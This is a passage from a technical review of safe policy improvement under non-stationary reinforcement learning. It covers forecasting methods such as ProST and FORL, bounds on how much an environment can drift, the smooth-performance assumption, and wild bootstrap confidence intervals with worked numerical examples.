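| Swimmer, slowest | −0.40 | −0.08 | 0.57 |
| Swimmer, fastest | −0.23 | 0.10 | 2.81 |
| Half-cheetah, slowest | −83.79 | −24.89 | −19.69 |
| Half-cheetah, fastest | −84.73 | −20.50 | −20.52 |
| Half-cheetah, series A | −76.67 | −40.67 | 83.74 |
| Hopper, slowest | 98.38 | 92.88 | 92.77 |
| Hopper, fastest | 97.63 | 96.86 | 102.48 |

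ProST-G beat Pro-OLS in 17 of the 21 settings. Lee and colleagues write that it consistently outperformed the model-free methods except on the two real series, but Pro-OLS was also ahead in the two slowest hopper settings. The comparison mixes the benefit of forecasting with the benefit of a stronger learning algorithm. On the half-cheetah with sine-wave drift, MBPO achieved nearly all of ProST-G's improvement over Pro-OLS without any forecast. Forecasting made a clear difference on the swimmer with sine-wave drift and on the half-cheetah with the real series.

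ProST also accounts for changes in the environment while a policy trains. Longer training gives a better policy for the predicted environment, but the prediction must then be made from fewer observations and further ahead. *Pausing Policy Learning in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2024) also studies timing. It estimates the value of each action in each state at past times and forecasts future values as a weighted sum of those estimates. This method needs enough recorded trajectories to estimate all the values, but it doesn't need to observe a drift parameter. The bound on the forecast error grows with the size of the weights, whose sum of squares was 1.1 in the five-episode example. In three test environments, holding the policy fixed for part of the time gave higher rewards than updating it continuously.

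Both Prognosticator and ProST keep collecting data as they learn, and both need to observe the state correctly. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (Ada, Martius and colleagues, 2025) drops these requirements for a narrower kind of drift. The rewards and transitions stay the same, but a hidden error shifts every reading of the state by an amount that is constant within each episode, as when a robot's sensor calibration changes from day to day. The method, FORL, needs a fixed dataset with correct states from before the drift began. It also needs the true errors of past episodes, which become available after a delay. A general-purpose time-series model uses these past errors to forecast the coming ones.

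Within an episode, FORL checks the forecast against the agent's movements. If a robot in a maze moves north three times and then hits a wall, it must have started three steps south of some wall. A second model, trained on the old dataset, predicts positions that fit the recent movements, and FORL picks the forecast samples closest to them. In a large maze, the average score over five real-world error series was 3.5 without correction, 7.1 with the forecast alone and 38.8 with FORL. On one of the series, acting on a bad forecast alone lowered the score from 16.2 without correction to 2.4. When no past errors were available, the movement model alone did about as well as the methods that relied on forecasts.

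Two papers from 2026 use forecasts of the environment to restrict what a system may do. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) infers a hidden driving context from observations, predicts how it will change and sets safety constraints for the expected conditions. This substantially reduced collisions in driving environments, including at drift intensities outside the training range. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts a situation as unsafe if the forecast change would come faster than the learner can adapt. In a driving test, this reduced violations mainly in short periods around context changes.

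## What must be assumed about the speed and shape of drift

Every forecast depends on some link between past and future episodes. Chandak and colleagues note that without one, a policy's future performance could be anywhere between the worst and best possible outcomes, regardless of what the records contain.

Two imaginary shops show why neither more data nor a better algorithm would help. For 1,000 days, customers at both shops have the same tastes. On day 1,001, customers at one shop start to prefer the candidate policy's promotions, while those at the other start to prefer the baseline's. Nothing in the records distinguishes the shops, so any algorithm adopts the candidate equally often in both. At a safety level of 95%, it may adopt the candidate at most 5% of the time in the shop where the candidate is worse, so it also does so at most 5% of the time in the shop where the candidate is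 better.

A useful algorithm therefore needs an assumption that rules out one of the two shops. The assumption can limit how much the environment can change, fix the shape of each policy's performance over time, or make each performance value depend on the most recent ones.

### A limit on each change in the environment

Suppose that between any two consecutive episodes, for every state and action, the expected reward changes by at most ε_R. Suppose also that the transition probabilities change by at most ε_P, which is the sum of the absolute changes over all possible next states. Moving a probability of 0.0005 from one next state to another counts as 0.001, because one probability falls and the other rises. Under these conditions, Chandak and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that no policy's performance can change by more than Lδ over δ episodes, where

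L = γR_max ε_P / (1 − γ)² + ε_R / (1 − γ)

Here γ is the discount factor and R_max is the largest reward in absolute value. The proof has four steps:

1. Split the change over δ episodes into δ changes between neighbouring episodes. If each is at most L, the total is at most Lδ.
2. Write performance as 1/(1 − γ) times an average reward. The average weights each state by the share of discounted time that the policy spends there.
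3. Hold the shares fixed and let the rewards change. The average moves by at most ε_R, and multiplying by 1/(1 − γ) gives the second term of L.
4. Let the shares change. An altered transition affects the state at every later step, so the shares can change by up to γε_P/(1 − γ) in total. Multiplying by R_max and by 1/(1 − γ) gives the first term, with its square.

If γ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and both changes equal 0.001, the first term is 9.9 and the second is 0.1, so L is about 10 per episode. Returns lie between −100 and 100, a span of 200, so after 20 episodes the bound allows any possible return. It is of little use even for the next episode, because the candidate's performance could fall by 10 while the baseline's rises by 10. A test that bounds the two separately would therefore require a lead of 20 today. With γ = 0.9, L is only 0.1 and returns span 20, so the bound remains informative for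 up to 200 episodes.

Chandak and colleagues describe the bound as tight and give an example in which it holds with equality. In one episode, the only action in the starting state earns +1 for certain. In the next, the same action earns +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1, so the expected reward falls from 1 to 0.8, and this change of 0.2 equals the bound. But the example sets γ = 0, so only the first reward counts and the transition term disappears. The example therefore shows that the reward term is tight in one-step problems, but it doesn't show whether the transition term, which makes up 99% of L in the illustration, is larger than necessary.

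Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, answer that question for a bound of the same kind. The usual proof adds an error in the transition probabilities at every step, until the sum exceeds the total probability. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the two distributions over states still overlap, which cannot fall below zero. The table applies their bound to the same illustration, rescaled to rewards between −1 and 1.

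| Episodes ahead | Largest change under Theorem 1 | Largest change under Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 50 | 40 |
| 10 | 100 | 67 |
| 20 | 200 (the full span) | 100 |
| 100 | 200 (the full span) | 168 |

The newer bound is much lower over long periods but nearly the same for the next episode. It can't be improved, because Lobel and Parr construct an environment that reaches it. In a version with the illustration's numbers, a policy receives a reward of 1 at every step for ever, so its performance is 100. In the next episode, each step has a 0.0005 probability of leading to a state where the reward is −1 for ever. This change alone lowers the policy's performance to about 90.6.

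The bound is large because some environments can change that much. Most are less extreme, since a policy usually recovers from a bad state, but limiting the size of each change doesn't rule out permanent traps. Using the bound also requires knowing ε_P and ε_R, and we can't determine from past data how large the next change will be.

### Planning for the worst permitted change

A limit on change is more useful for planning a few steps ahead. *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lecarpentier and Rachelson, 2019) considers an environment that changes at every decision instead of between episodes. The system has the exact current rewards and transition probabilities but not their future values. Each can change only by a limited amount per unit of time.

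Lecarpentier and Rachelson measure changes in the transition probabilities with the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability moves and how far. On a map, a gust of wind that pushes a glider one square off course counts as a smaller change than one that pushes it ten squares with the same probability. The sum of absolute changes in Theorem 1 would be the same for both gusts.

The Risk-Averse Tree-Search (RATS) algorithm builds a tree of possible actions and outcomes. At each branch it assumes the worst change within the limits, in which the expected reward drops by the full allowance and as much probability as possible shifts to the worst next state. It then picks the action with the best value under these assumptions. To keep the search manageable, it compares each future moment only with the present one, so the assumed changes between neighbouring moments can exceed the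 limit.

In the test, an agent stood between two bridges with holes worth −1 beside them. Each bridge led to a goal worth +1, and the goal on the right was closer. Moves initially worked as intended, but one or both bridges grew slippery over time. A planner that planned as if current conditions would last always went right. It did well when only the left bridge became slippery and badly when only the right one did. RATS always took the longer route to the left, and its average return varied less between the cases. It also had the highest average over the worst 5% of returns, above even a planner given the future changes in advance, because that planner maximised the overall average.

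RATS gives up some return in favourable cases for protection in unfavourable ones. The search covered only six steps, and the computation it needs grows exponentially with depth. RATS also doesn't compare its policy with a baseline, so it doesn't provide the guarantee that safe policy improvement requires.

### A limit on the total change

Another approach limits the total change instead of each change. *Non-stationary Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines the *variation budget* as the sum, over the whole run, of the largest changes in any expected reward and in any set of transition probabilities between consecutive episodes. *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2020) notes that this covers both slow drift and sudden jumps. A budget of 1 permits a change of 0.001 in each of 1,000 episodes, or a single change of 1.

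Variation budgets are mainly used to bound regret, the measure used in the Prognosticator experiments. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls it *dynamic regret* when the best policy changes over time. *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2020) combined variation budgets with dynamic regret for problems with many states, following earlier work on bandits, which have only one. More recently, *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures drift with a variation budget and success with dynamic regret.

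*Online Learning of Whittle Indices for Restless Bandits with Non-Stationary Transition Kernels* (2025) gives a typical bound. Apart from a term for estimating the budget, regret over T episodes with a total change of V grows at most roughly as T^(2/3) × V^(1/3). If V stays fixed while T becomes eight times as large, the bound becomes four times as large, so the bound on average regret per episode halves. Under steady drift, V grows in proportion to T and so does the bound, so the average regret need not shrink.

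As with Prognosticator, a low average loss can hide a bad episode. The budget doesn't prevent one, because all of the remaining change could happen before the next episode. The algorithm in *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* must also be given the budget, or an upper limit on it, unless an extra layer of learning tunes the algorithm during the run.

### The smooth-performance assumption

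Because limits on the environment say so little about performance, Chandak and colleagues make an assumption about performance itself. Let Mᵢ be the decision problem that occurs in episode i, and let φ(i) be a row of d known functions of time. The *smooth-performance assumption* states that for every policy π there are a fixed column of coefficients w and independent noises ξᵢ with mean zero such that

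ρ(π, Mᵢ) = φ(i)w + ξᵢ for every i from 1 to k + δ

The noise represents chance variation in the environment, such as a day when a patient is unusually active. Averaging over it leaves the performance ρ(π, i) = φ(i)w. The coefficients and the noise can differ between policies, and the noise can vary in size between episodes and have an unknown distribution.

The assumption has to hold for every policy because nobody knows in advance which one the search will select. A good fit for the baseline doesn't show that the candidate's performance follows a curve of the same family. The assumption also has to hold through episode k + δ, the one being forecast, so that the coefficients that describe the past records still apply when the new policy runs.

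The functions in φ have to be known ahead of time, and only their coefficients come from the data. If φ contains just the constant 1, the assumption is that performance stays fixed, as in methods for stationary environments. Chandak and colleagues mostly use *Fourier features*, which are sine and cosine waves with one, two, three or more cycles per period. Their proof that the confidence interval becomes accurate as data accumulate also uses these features.

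A finite set of such waves has strong implications:

- **The pattern repeats.** Every wave completes a whole number of cycles per period, so their sum returns to the same values in each period. A permanent upward trend doesn't fit.
- **There are no jumps.** Sines and cosines are continuous, so a sudden fall after damage to a robot appears in the fitted curve as a gradual decline that starts too early. Chandak and colleagues state that their method is not ensured to be safe in such cases.
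- **Disturbances don't persist.** If an infection affects a patient for a week, the noise on Monday helps predict the noise on Tuesday, which violates independence. When neighbouring noises have a correlation of 0.5 that fades geometrically, the variance of a long average is three times what it would be under independence (illustration). A method that ignores this produces intervals that are too narrow.

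### Choosing the period

The printed Fourier features are sin(2πnx) and cos(2πnx) for n = 1 to d, plus a constant, with a common scaling factor, where x is the episode number. Since x is always a whole number, every sine is 0 and every cosine is 1. The features are therefore the same in every episode and can't describe any trend. The matrix ΦᵀΦ in the least-squares formula also has no inverse, so the fit has no unique solution.

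Episode number i therefore has to be rescaled to x = i/P, where P is the length of the period in episodes. The choice of P can determine the forecast. Suppose a policy's performance rises by 1 each episode, from 1 in episode 1 to 100 in episode 100. If P is 101, episode 101 has the same features as episode 0, just before the record starts. The fitted curve then has to join its high end to its low end, and the forecast for episode 101 is 50.5, the average of the record. Adding more waves doesn't change this forecast.

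If P is 202, the record covers only half a period. A constant with one sine and one cosine now gives a forecast of about 91 for episode 101, much closer to the 101 that a straight line would give. But the curve then turns down, and its forecast for episode 151 is about 51. This decline comes entirely from the choice of period, since there was no sign of one in the data.

When the cycle is known, as with a shop whose sales follow the calendar, the period P can be set to one year, and several years of records show whether the pattern repeats. With less than one full period of data, the features can fit the past closely, but the forecast depends mostly on the choice of P.

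### How changes in the environment affect performance

Another reviewer of the work by Chandak and colleagues wrote that they had no good intuition for what smooth performance means for drift in rewards and transitions. They wondered whether smoothness was directly tied to a limit on the speed of change, as in Theorem 1.

Smooth performance and a small limit on daily changes do not imply each other. If rewards move up or down by 0.001 at random each day and every move is permanent, each change is small, but the moves accumulate, so the noise is no longer independent and smooth performance fails. If rewards instead follow a yearly wave plus a large new disturbance each day, smooth performance can hold because it restricts only the average curve, but the limit on daily changes would have to be large.

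In one-step decisions, a policy's performance is a weighted average of the actions' expected rewards, so if the chosen waves can fit each action's expected reward, they can fit every policy's performance. With several steps, the steps' probabilities multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that a task succeeds only if two steps in a row succeed, each with probability 0.5 + 0.3 cos θ, where θ advances with time. The probability of success is the square of this, or 0.295 + 0.3 cos θ + 0.045 cos 2θ. The last term is a wave twice as fast as the one in the environment. A policy that needs six steps in a row would add waves up to six times as fast, so a φ that suits one policy may be too simple for another.

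The assumption is even harder to justify in the diabetes simulator, where the drifting parameters enter nonlinear differential equations. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that the exact performance trend of any policy is unknown there and that the assumption may fail. They regard it as a plausible approximation when patients respond gradually to treatment, users' interests shift or a robot's battery wears out.

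A third reviewer questioned how many real problems would satisfy the assumption, and asked whether adding a variable to the state would remove the drift. If the variable is time itself, the problem becomes formally stationary, but the data contain no examples of future times. As Lecarpentier and Rachelson observe, an agent can't explore along the time axis. A variable such as insulin sensitivity is more useful because its future values may resemble past ones, but the system still has to forecast it.

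### Relying on recent values

A forecast with Fourier features uses a single set of coefficients for the whole record. An autoregressive model such as ARIMA makes the more local assumption that a fixed rule links each value to the preceding ones, and the curve it produces doesn't have to repeat. After a persistent shift, its forecast starts from the new level. Chandak and colleagues suggest relaxing their assumption by using such models with versions of the bootstrap designed for correlated noise.

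Forecasts become more uncertain the further ahead they reach. If performance moves by an independent random step with a standard deviation of 1 in each episode, the standard deviation of the forecast error is 1 after one episode and 5 after 25, even if today's level is known exactly. In practice, today's level is also uncertain, because the method has only noisy importance sampling estimates of it. Suppose true performance has a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring episodes, and the estimates add independent noise with a variance of 4. The correlation between neighbouring estimates is then only 0.18, so a simple autoregression fitted to them would predict that shifts in performance fade almost at once. ARIMA's moving-average term can correct for this, but only with enough data to separate the noise from the drift.

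The quantity to forecast also depends on whether shifts persist. Under the smooth-performance assumption, past disturbances don't help predict the next one, so the right quantity is the average performance over all possible environments. If shifts persist, it is the expected performance given the shifts that have already happened.

Forecasts of the environment can also be local. Lee and colleagues' method, for example, predicts the next drift parameter from a fixed number of recent observations. Tomashevskiy's safety guarantee requires the uncertainty region around each forecast to contain the true driving context as often as claimed. A region that is well calibrated on past drives may be too small once the context starts to change in a new way.

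### Testing the assumption on past data

Chandak and colleagues recommend running *goodness-of-fit tests* before relying on the smooth-performance assumption. These tests check whether the differences between the data and a fitted curve look like noise, and they can detect some failures. For example, if a straight line lies above the estimates at both ends of the record and below them in the middle, the trend is probably curved.

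A curve that passes may still be wrong. Suppose performance in episode i is either 10 + 0.02i, a straight line, or 10 + 5 sin(i/250), a slow wave. Over the first 100 episodes, the two differ by at most about 0.05, so no test could reliably tell them apart if the estimates have noise with a standard deviation of 1. The choice hardly matters for forecasting episode 101, where the two are still almost equal. But by episode 400, the line is at 18 and the wave is at 15.

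Importance sampling adds noise, which makes a bad model easier to accept and so weakens the check where forecasts are least reliable. Choosing a model can also introduce error. Chandak and colleagues propose using the tests to find the best-fitting time-series model, but an interval then computed from the same data ignores the uncertainty in that choice.

A more direct check is to hide the latest episodes, forecast them from the earlier ones and compare the forecasts with the actual results, as Thomas and colleagues did with the marketing data. The hidden period should be as long as the new policy will run. This tests extrapolation as well as fit, and a model that fails it is a poor basis for a safety test. But passing shows only that the pattern continued at that point in the past, and both shops from the start of this section would pass on day 1,000.

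## A confidence interval for the forecast: the wild bootstrap

A real record contains only one run, so it gives one forecast and no direct measure of that forecast's error. We could measure the error directly if we could restart the patient from day 1 many times, with different meals, illnesses and random dosing choices each time. Each rerun would give a new performance series and a new forecast for episode k + δ, and the spread of the forecasts would show how far off a single one can be.

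In their 2020 paper on safe policy improvement, Chandak and colleagues used the *wild bootstrap* to put a confidence interval around a policy's forecast performance. They knew of no earlier method for doing this. The wild bootstrap keeps the fitted trend, gives each deviation from it a random sign and refits the curve. Repeating this can produce hundreds of simulated reruns from one record.

### Why the usual intervals fit badly

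A textbook interval for a regression forecast uses Student's t distribution. It is exact if the noise is normal with the same variance in every episode, but importance sampling breaks both conditions. The estimates are fairly steady when the behaviour policy was close to the evaluated one, because the weights are near 1, but when the two policies differed a lot, most estimates are near zero and a few are huge.

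Unequal noise matters because a forecast depends on some episodes more than others. In the five-episode example, the straight-line weights were −0.4, −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. As an illustration, suppose the noise has a variance of 1 in the first three episodes and 16 in the last two, after a change of behaviour policy. The forecast's variance is about 14.5. A formula that assumes equal noise would use the average variance, 7, for every episode and give 7.7, about half the true figure.

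The common bootstrap methods have related problems:

- Residual resampling shuffles the deviations from the fitted curve between episodes. A large deviation from a noisy episode can land in a quiet one and the reverse, so this method also treats the noise as equal.
- Pairs resampling draws episodes with replacement, each with its estimate. A new record may contain episode 5 three times and episode 1 never, although in any real rerun each episode would occur exactly once. With five episodes, one draw in 625 repeats a single episode five times, which leaves no slope to fit.
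- Block resampling copies whole stretches of neighbouring episodes to preserve their correlation. It assumes a stationary process, in which a stretch from the first year could equally have occurred in the third.

Djogbenou, MacKinnon and Nielsen (2019), in *Asymptotic Theory and Wild Bootstrap Inference with Clustered Errors*, write that pairs resampling is generally less reliable than the wild bootstrap when noise levels differ. The wild bootstrap leaves every deviation in its own episode and changes only its sign, so each episode keeps its own noise level.

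### The procedure

For a given policy, the steps are:

1. Fit the chosen functions of time to the performance series by least squares, and extend the curve to get the forecast ρ̂ for episode k + δ.
2. Subtract the fitted value from each estimate. The results are the residuals e₁ to eₖ, which stand in for the unknown noise.
3. Compute the forecast's standard error ŝ from ŝ² = c₁²e₁² + … + cₖ²eₖ², where c₁ to cₖ are the forecast weights. This standard error is called *robust* because each episode contributes its own squared residual instead of a shared average.
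4. Multiply each residual by +1 or −1 with equal probability, and add the result to the fitted curve. This gives a pseudo-series.
5. Fit the curve to the pseudo-series in the same way. Call the new forecast ρ̂* and its standard error ŝ*, and record the statistic t* = (ρ̂* − ρ̂) / ŝ*.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 many times and sort the statistics.
7. Read off the quantiles of t*. For a 95% interval, α is 0.05, and the quantiles are the values with 2.5% and 97.5% of the statistics below them.

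The interval is

[ ρ̂ − ŝ × t*(1 − α/2), ρ̂ − ŝ × t*(α/2) ]

In the pseudo-series, the fitted curve stands in for the true performance, so the error of each new forecast, ρ̂* − ρ̂, is known exactly. The method assumes that the real forecast errs in the same way. The upper quantile sets the lower end of the interval because a large positive t* means that the forecast was too high. If that happens often, the true performance may be well below ρ̂.

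### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose the estimates for five episodes are 4, 7, 5, 8 and 6. The best straight line passes through 5, 5.5, 6, 6.5 and 7, so the forecast for episode 6 is 7.5 and the residuals are −1, 1.5, −1, 1.5 and −1. The squared standard error is

0.16 × 1 + 0.01 × 2.25 + 0.04 × 1 + 0.25 × 2.25 + 0.64 × 1 = 1.425

and the standard error is 1.19. The table shows four of the possible sign patterns.

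| Signs | Pseudo-series | Forecast | Standard error | t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + + + + + | 4, 7, 5, 8, 6 | 7.5 | 1.19 | 0 |
| + − + + − | 4, 4, 5, 8, 8 | 9.4 | 0.60 | 3.16 |
| − + − + − | 6, 7, 7, 8, 8 | 8.7 | 0.24 | 5.03 |
| + − + − + | 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 | 6.3 | 0.24 | −5.03 |

In the third row, every residual is now positive. The whole series has moved up and lies almost on a straight line, so the standard error is small even though the forecast is off by 1.2. The same can happen with real data if the noise shifts all the estimates in the same direction, making the fit look excellent when the forecast is wrong. The extreme values of t* account for this possibility.

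With five episodes there are only 2⁵ = 32 sign patterns. Each makes up 3.1% of the distribution, so no quantile can separate the top 2.5%. The best available choice is the most extreme value on each side, which gives an interval from 1.5 to 13.5. Using the next largest statistic, 3.82, would narrow the interval to 2.9 to 12.1, so a single pattern determines the result. With ten episodes there are 1,024 patterns, about 25 of them in the top 2.5%.

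Longer records have too many patterns to list, so the procedure draws them at random. Chandak and colleagues used 500 draws in the safety test, which leaves 12 or 13 values in a 2.5% tail. Because the draws are random, the estimated quantile may cut off anywhere from about 1% to 4%. More draws reduce this error but take more computing time, and they can't make up for a short record.

### Why the statistic includes a standard error

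A simpler version, the *percentile method*, skips the standard errors and takes quantiles of the pseudo-forecasts directly. In the example it gives an interval from 5.2 to 9.8, less than half as wide as the one that uses standard errors. This interval is too narrow because the line was fitted to the same five points, which makes the residuals smaller than the actual noise.

The robust standard error has the same weakness. In an illustration with five episodes, each with a noise variance of 1, the forecast's true variance is 1.1, but the squared standard error averages only 0.53. This happens because the fit absorbs the most noise at the ends of the record, and the last episode has the largest weight in the forecast. The pseudo-series go through the same fit, so their standard errors also tend to be too small. This makes their t* values larger, which widens the final interval and partly corrects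 the problem.

Chandak and colleagues use the percentile method while they search for a candidate policy, because speed matters more than accuracy at that stage. They use the full statistic in the test that decides whether the candidate replaces the baseline.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main theoretical result, Theorem 2 of the 2020 paper, concerns a record that grows without limit. It requires the smooth-performance assumption, full support, independent trajectories and Fourier features. Under these conditions, as k → ∞,

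Pr( the interval contains ρ(π, k + δ) ) → 1 − α

The central step of the proof is a result from econometrics. Djogbenou and colleagues showed that wild bootstrap intervals for regressions with clustered errors become accurate as the number of clusters grows. Errors in the same cluster may be correlated, like the test results of pupils at one school, but errors in different clusters are independent. Independent episodes are the special case with one observation per cluster.

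The proof in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs (Supplementary Material)* applies that result as follows:

1. The noise in the estimates is independent between episodes and has mean zero. Part of it comes from chance variation in the environment, which the smooth-performance assumption covers. The rest comes from importance sampling, which is unbiased and uses a separate trajectory for each episode.
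2. The noise is bounded. Rewards have a maximum size, and every action had a probability above some fixed number c, so the importance weights can't exceed a fixed limit.
3. The true performance φ(k + δ)w is a linear combination of the regression coefficients, which is the kind of quantity that the econometric theorem covers.
4. The theorem then implies that the distribution of t* approaches that of the real statistic, (ρ̂ − ρ(π, k + δ)) / ŝ. The quantiles of t* can therefore replace the unknown quantiles of the real one.

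If c is 0.1 and an episode has ten decisions, the limit in step 2 allows a weight almost as large as 10¹⁰. The theorem still holds, but rare episodes with huge weights may keep the interval inaccurate for any realistic amount of data.

The fit also needs at least as many episodes as features. The proof requires only more than d episodes, where d is the number of different waves, but a constant plus a sine and a cosine for each wave makes 2d + 1 features. With fewer than 2d + 1 episodes, the coefficients have no unique solution.

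When performance follows a yearly cycle, the growth in k means many years of records, and not just many episodes within one year.

The theorem doesn't specify how many episodes are enough. According to the supplementary material, the coverage error of Student's t shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, while bootstrap methods can reach rates between 1/√k and 1/k^1.5. Four times as many episodes would halve the error at the slower rate and cut it to an eighth at the faster one. A later paper by the same group gives only the slower rate for the wild bootstrap under drift. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals have no guaranteed coverage for a finite number of episodes.

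The guarantee also holds only for a single policy chosen without looking at the data. As in a fixed environment, the final interval therefore has to come from episodes that the policy search did not use.

### Expected and actual performance

The interval covers ρ(π, k + δ), the average performance over all the environments that might occur in episode k + δ. It doesn't cover ρ(π, Mₖ₊δ), the performance in the environment that does occur, or the return that the patient actually experiences.

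More data narrow the confidence interval but don't reduce the chance variation in the environment. Suppose, for example, that this variation has a standard deviation of 1. After 10,000 episodes, a straight line fitted to estimates with this much noise gives a 95% interval of about ±0.04 for the forecast at the next episode, but the performance in that episode still varies by about ±2 around the line.

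The interval covers expected performance, which is also what the safety condition compares. A user who needs protection against individual bad episodes needs a wider *prediction interval*, which adds the variation of a new episode to the uncertainty about the curve. The method's pseudocode uses the label "prediction interval", but its formula leaves out this variation.

The interval can also be for a policy's average performance over the next δ episodes. Chandak and colleagues average the forecasts for those episodes and compute the standard error of the average. This average can be satisfactory even if one episode is suddenly bad. When drift is slow, the average is usually more relevant than a single episode's forecast, since the policy will run for the whole period.

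### Skewed estimates

Multiplying a residual e by a random sign gives pseudo-noise of e or −e, so its square is always e² and its fourth power is always e⁴, but its average cube is zero. The bootstrap therefore preserves the size of the noise but loses any asymmetry between positive and negative noise. Flipping every sign negates t*, as in the last two rows of the table, so the full distribution of t* is symmetric and the interval extends equally far in both directions.

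Importance-weighted returns are often far from symmetric. Suppose the evaluated policy always gives dose A, which earns a reward of 10, and the behaviour policy gave A only 10% of the time. The estimate is 100 in episodes with A and 0 in all others. The true performance is 10 in every episode, so a horizontal line is the correct model.

In about 8% of records with 40 episodes, dose A occurs once or never. If it never occurs, all the estimates and residuals are 0, so the interval is the single point 0. If it occurs once, the forecast is 2.5 and the upper end of the interval is about 5.7. Both intervals lie entirely below the true value. The upper bound is therefore too low about 8% of the time instead of the intended 2.5%, while the lower bound is too high only about 0.5% of the time (illustration).

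A low upper bound on the baseline's performance is dangerous because it makes the candidate look better by comparison. The problem is smaller if the baseline collected most of the data, since its weights are then close to 1. For a candidate, the failure mostly leads to a missed improvement.

Other multipliers can preserve some of the skew. Enno Mammen, the statistician who gave the wild bootstrap its name, proposed a pair of unequal values:

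| Multiplier v | Values | Average v² | Average v³ | Average v⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random signs | −1 or 1, each with probability 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mammen's weights | −0.618 with probability 0.724, or 1.618 with probability 0.276 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Standard normal | Any number | 1 | 0 | 3 |

With Mammen's weights, the pseudo-noise has the same average cube as the residual, so its distribution is skewed in the same direction. But its average fourth power is twice as large, which exaggerates the extremes. Any multiplier that preserves the average cube must at least double the average fourth power, because for any v with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of v⁴ is at least 1 plus the square of the average of v³.

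Davidson and Flachaire argued for random signs in *The wild bootstrap, tamed at last* (2008). They showed that signs give an exact test in one special case, and in their simulations signs had smaller errors than skewness-corrected weights in small and medium samples. Chandak and colleagues followed this advice. But the simulations were of general regressions, and importance weights can produce much stronger skew.

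In the dose example, Mammen's weights would not have helped, because with A given only once in 40 episodes, they raise the upper end of the interval only to about 6. Reweighting the residuals cannot supply information about returns that hardly appear in the data. A behaviour policy that gives A more often, or an estimator with less extreme weights, would address the cause.

### Correlated noise

Random signs also remove any correlation between neighbouring episodes. If a week's residuals are all negative because of an infection, independent signs make some of them positive, so they largely cancel and the pseudo-forecasts vary less than real forecasts would. In the earlier illustration, where correlation tripled the variance of a long average, an interval intended to have 95% coverage would contain the true average only about 74% of the time.

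Friedrich, Smeekes and Urbain (2018), in *Autoregressive Wild Bootstrap Inference for Nonparametric Trends*, use multipliers that change gradually. Each one depends on the one before:

vᵢ = γvᵢ₋₁ + uᵢ

where γ lies between 0 and 1, and uᵢ is independent normal noise with variance 1 − γ². Every multiplier then has a variance of 1, and multipliers h episodes apart have a correlation of γʰ. A run of negative residuals tends to stay together, either as a run of negative values or as a run of positive ones. If γ is 0, the method becomes an ordinary wild bootstrap with normal multipliers.

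Friedrich and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 simulated series per setting, each with 200 observations around a curved trend. The table shows how often intervals designed for 95% coverage contained the true trend at a given point, using the smoothest fit they tried.

| Correlation between neighbouring noises | γ = 0 | γ = 0.2 | γ = 0.4 | γ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.5% | 95.7% | 94.6% | 91.7% |
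| 0.2 | 91.0% | 91.7% | 91.3% | 88.7% |
| 0.5 | 78.1% | 81.4% | 83.1% | 81.5% |
| −0.5 | 99.7% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 97.7% |

The improvement is small. At a correlation of 0.5, the best setting still misses the trend 17% of the time, more than three times the intended rate. Friedrich and colleagues attribute these misses to the flexible curve fitting the noise when correlation pulls several neighbouring points to the same side. A larger γ doesn't solve this, and at γ = 0.6 coverage falls even when the noise is independent.

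Gaps in the record can improve the interval's coverage. Friedrich and colleagues developed the method for measurements of ethane in the air above the Swiss Alps, where clouds prevented almost 70% of the observations. In simulations with similar gaps and about the same number of usable observations, coverage under strong positive correlation rose to nearly 90%, because the remaining observations were further apart. Randomly dividing a policy's episodes between a training set and a test set creates similar gaps, so it should weaken the correlation within each set, but it also leaves fewer episodes in each.

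Their method can't be used for forecasts as it stands. It estimates the trend at each point from nearby observations, and its theory excludes points at the very beginning and end of the record, while a forecast lies beyond the end. The gradually changing multipliers could be combined with a least-squares curve that extends into the future, but neither the theory nor the simulated coverage rates apply to that combination.

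Cluster theory offers a different remedy if noise is correlated within a week but not between weeks. All seven days can share one random sign, and the standard error can be computed by summing each week's weighted residuals before squaring them. Djogbenou and colleagues allow any correlation inside a cluster. However, the effective sample is smaller, because 35 days make only five weeks, which brings the number of sign patterns back to 32. They also cite evidence that the clustered bootstrap can fail.

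### Intervals for quantiles and bad outcomes

Two insulin policies can have the same average return even if one occasionally causes dangerously low blood sugar. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (Chandak, Niekum and colleagues, 2021) extends the forecasts from the average return to the whole distribution of returns. This distribution can be used to compute the median, other quantiles and the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which is the average return in the worst cases, such as the worst 10%.

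Their estimator, UnO, works with the probability F(x) that a return is at most x. In a fixed environment the estimate is

F̂(x) = (1/n) × the sum of the importance weights of all episodes with a return of at most x

where n is the number of episodes and each weight is the product of the ratios for the entire episode. For a drifting environment, UnO treats each threshold x as a separate time series. An episode contributes its importance weight if its return was at most x, and 0 otherwise. A curve fitted to this series gives a forecast of F(x) for the future episode, and the wild bootstrap puts an interval around it.

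Repeating this at several thresholds gives a band for the whole distribution. The allowed failure probability has to be divided among the thresholds so that all the intervals hold simultaneously with probability 1 − α. Between thresholds, F can still be bounded because it never decreases. For example, the probability of a return of at most 6 can't be below the probability of a return of at most 4.

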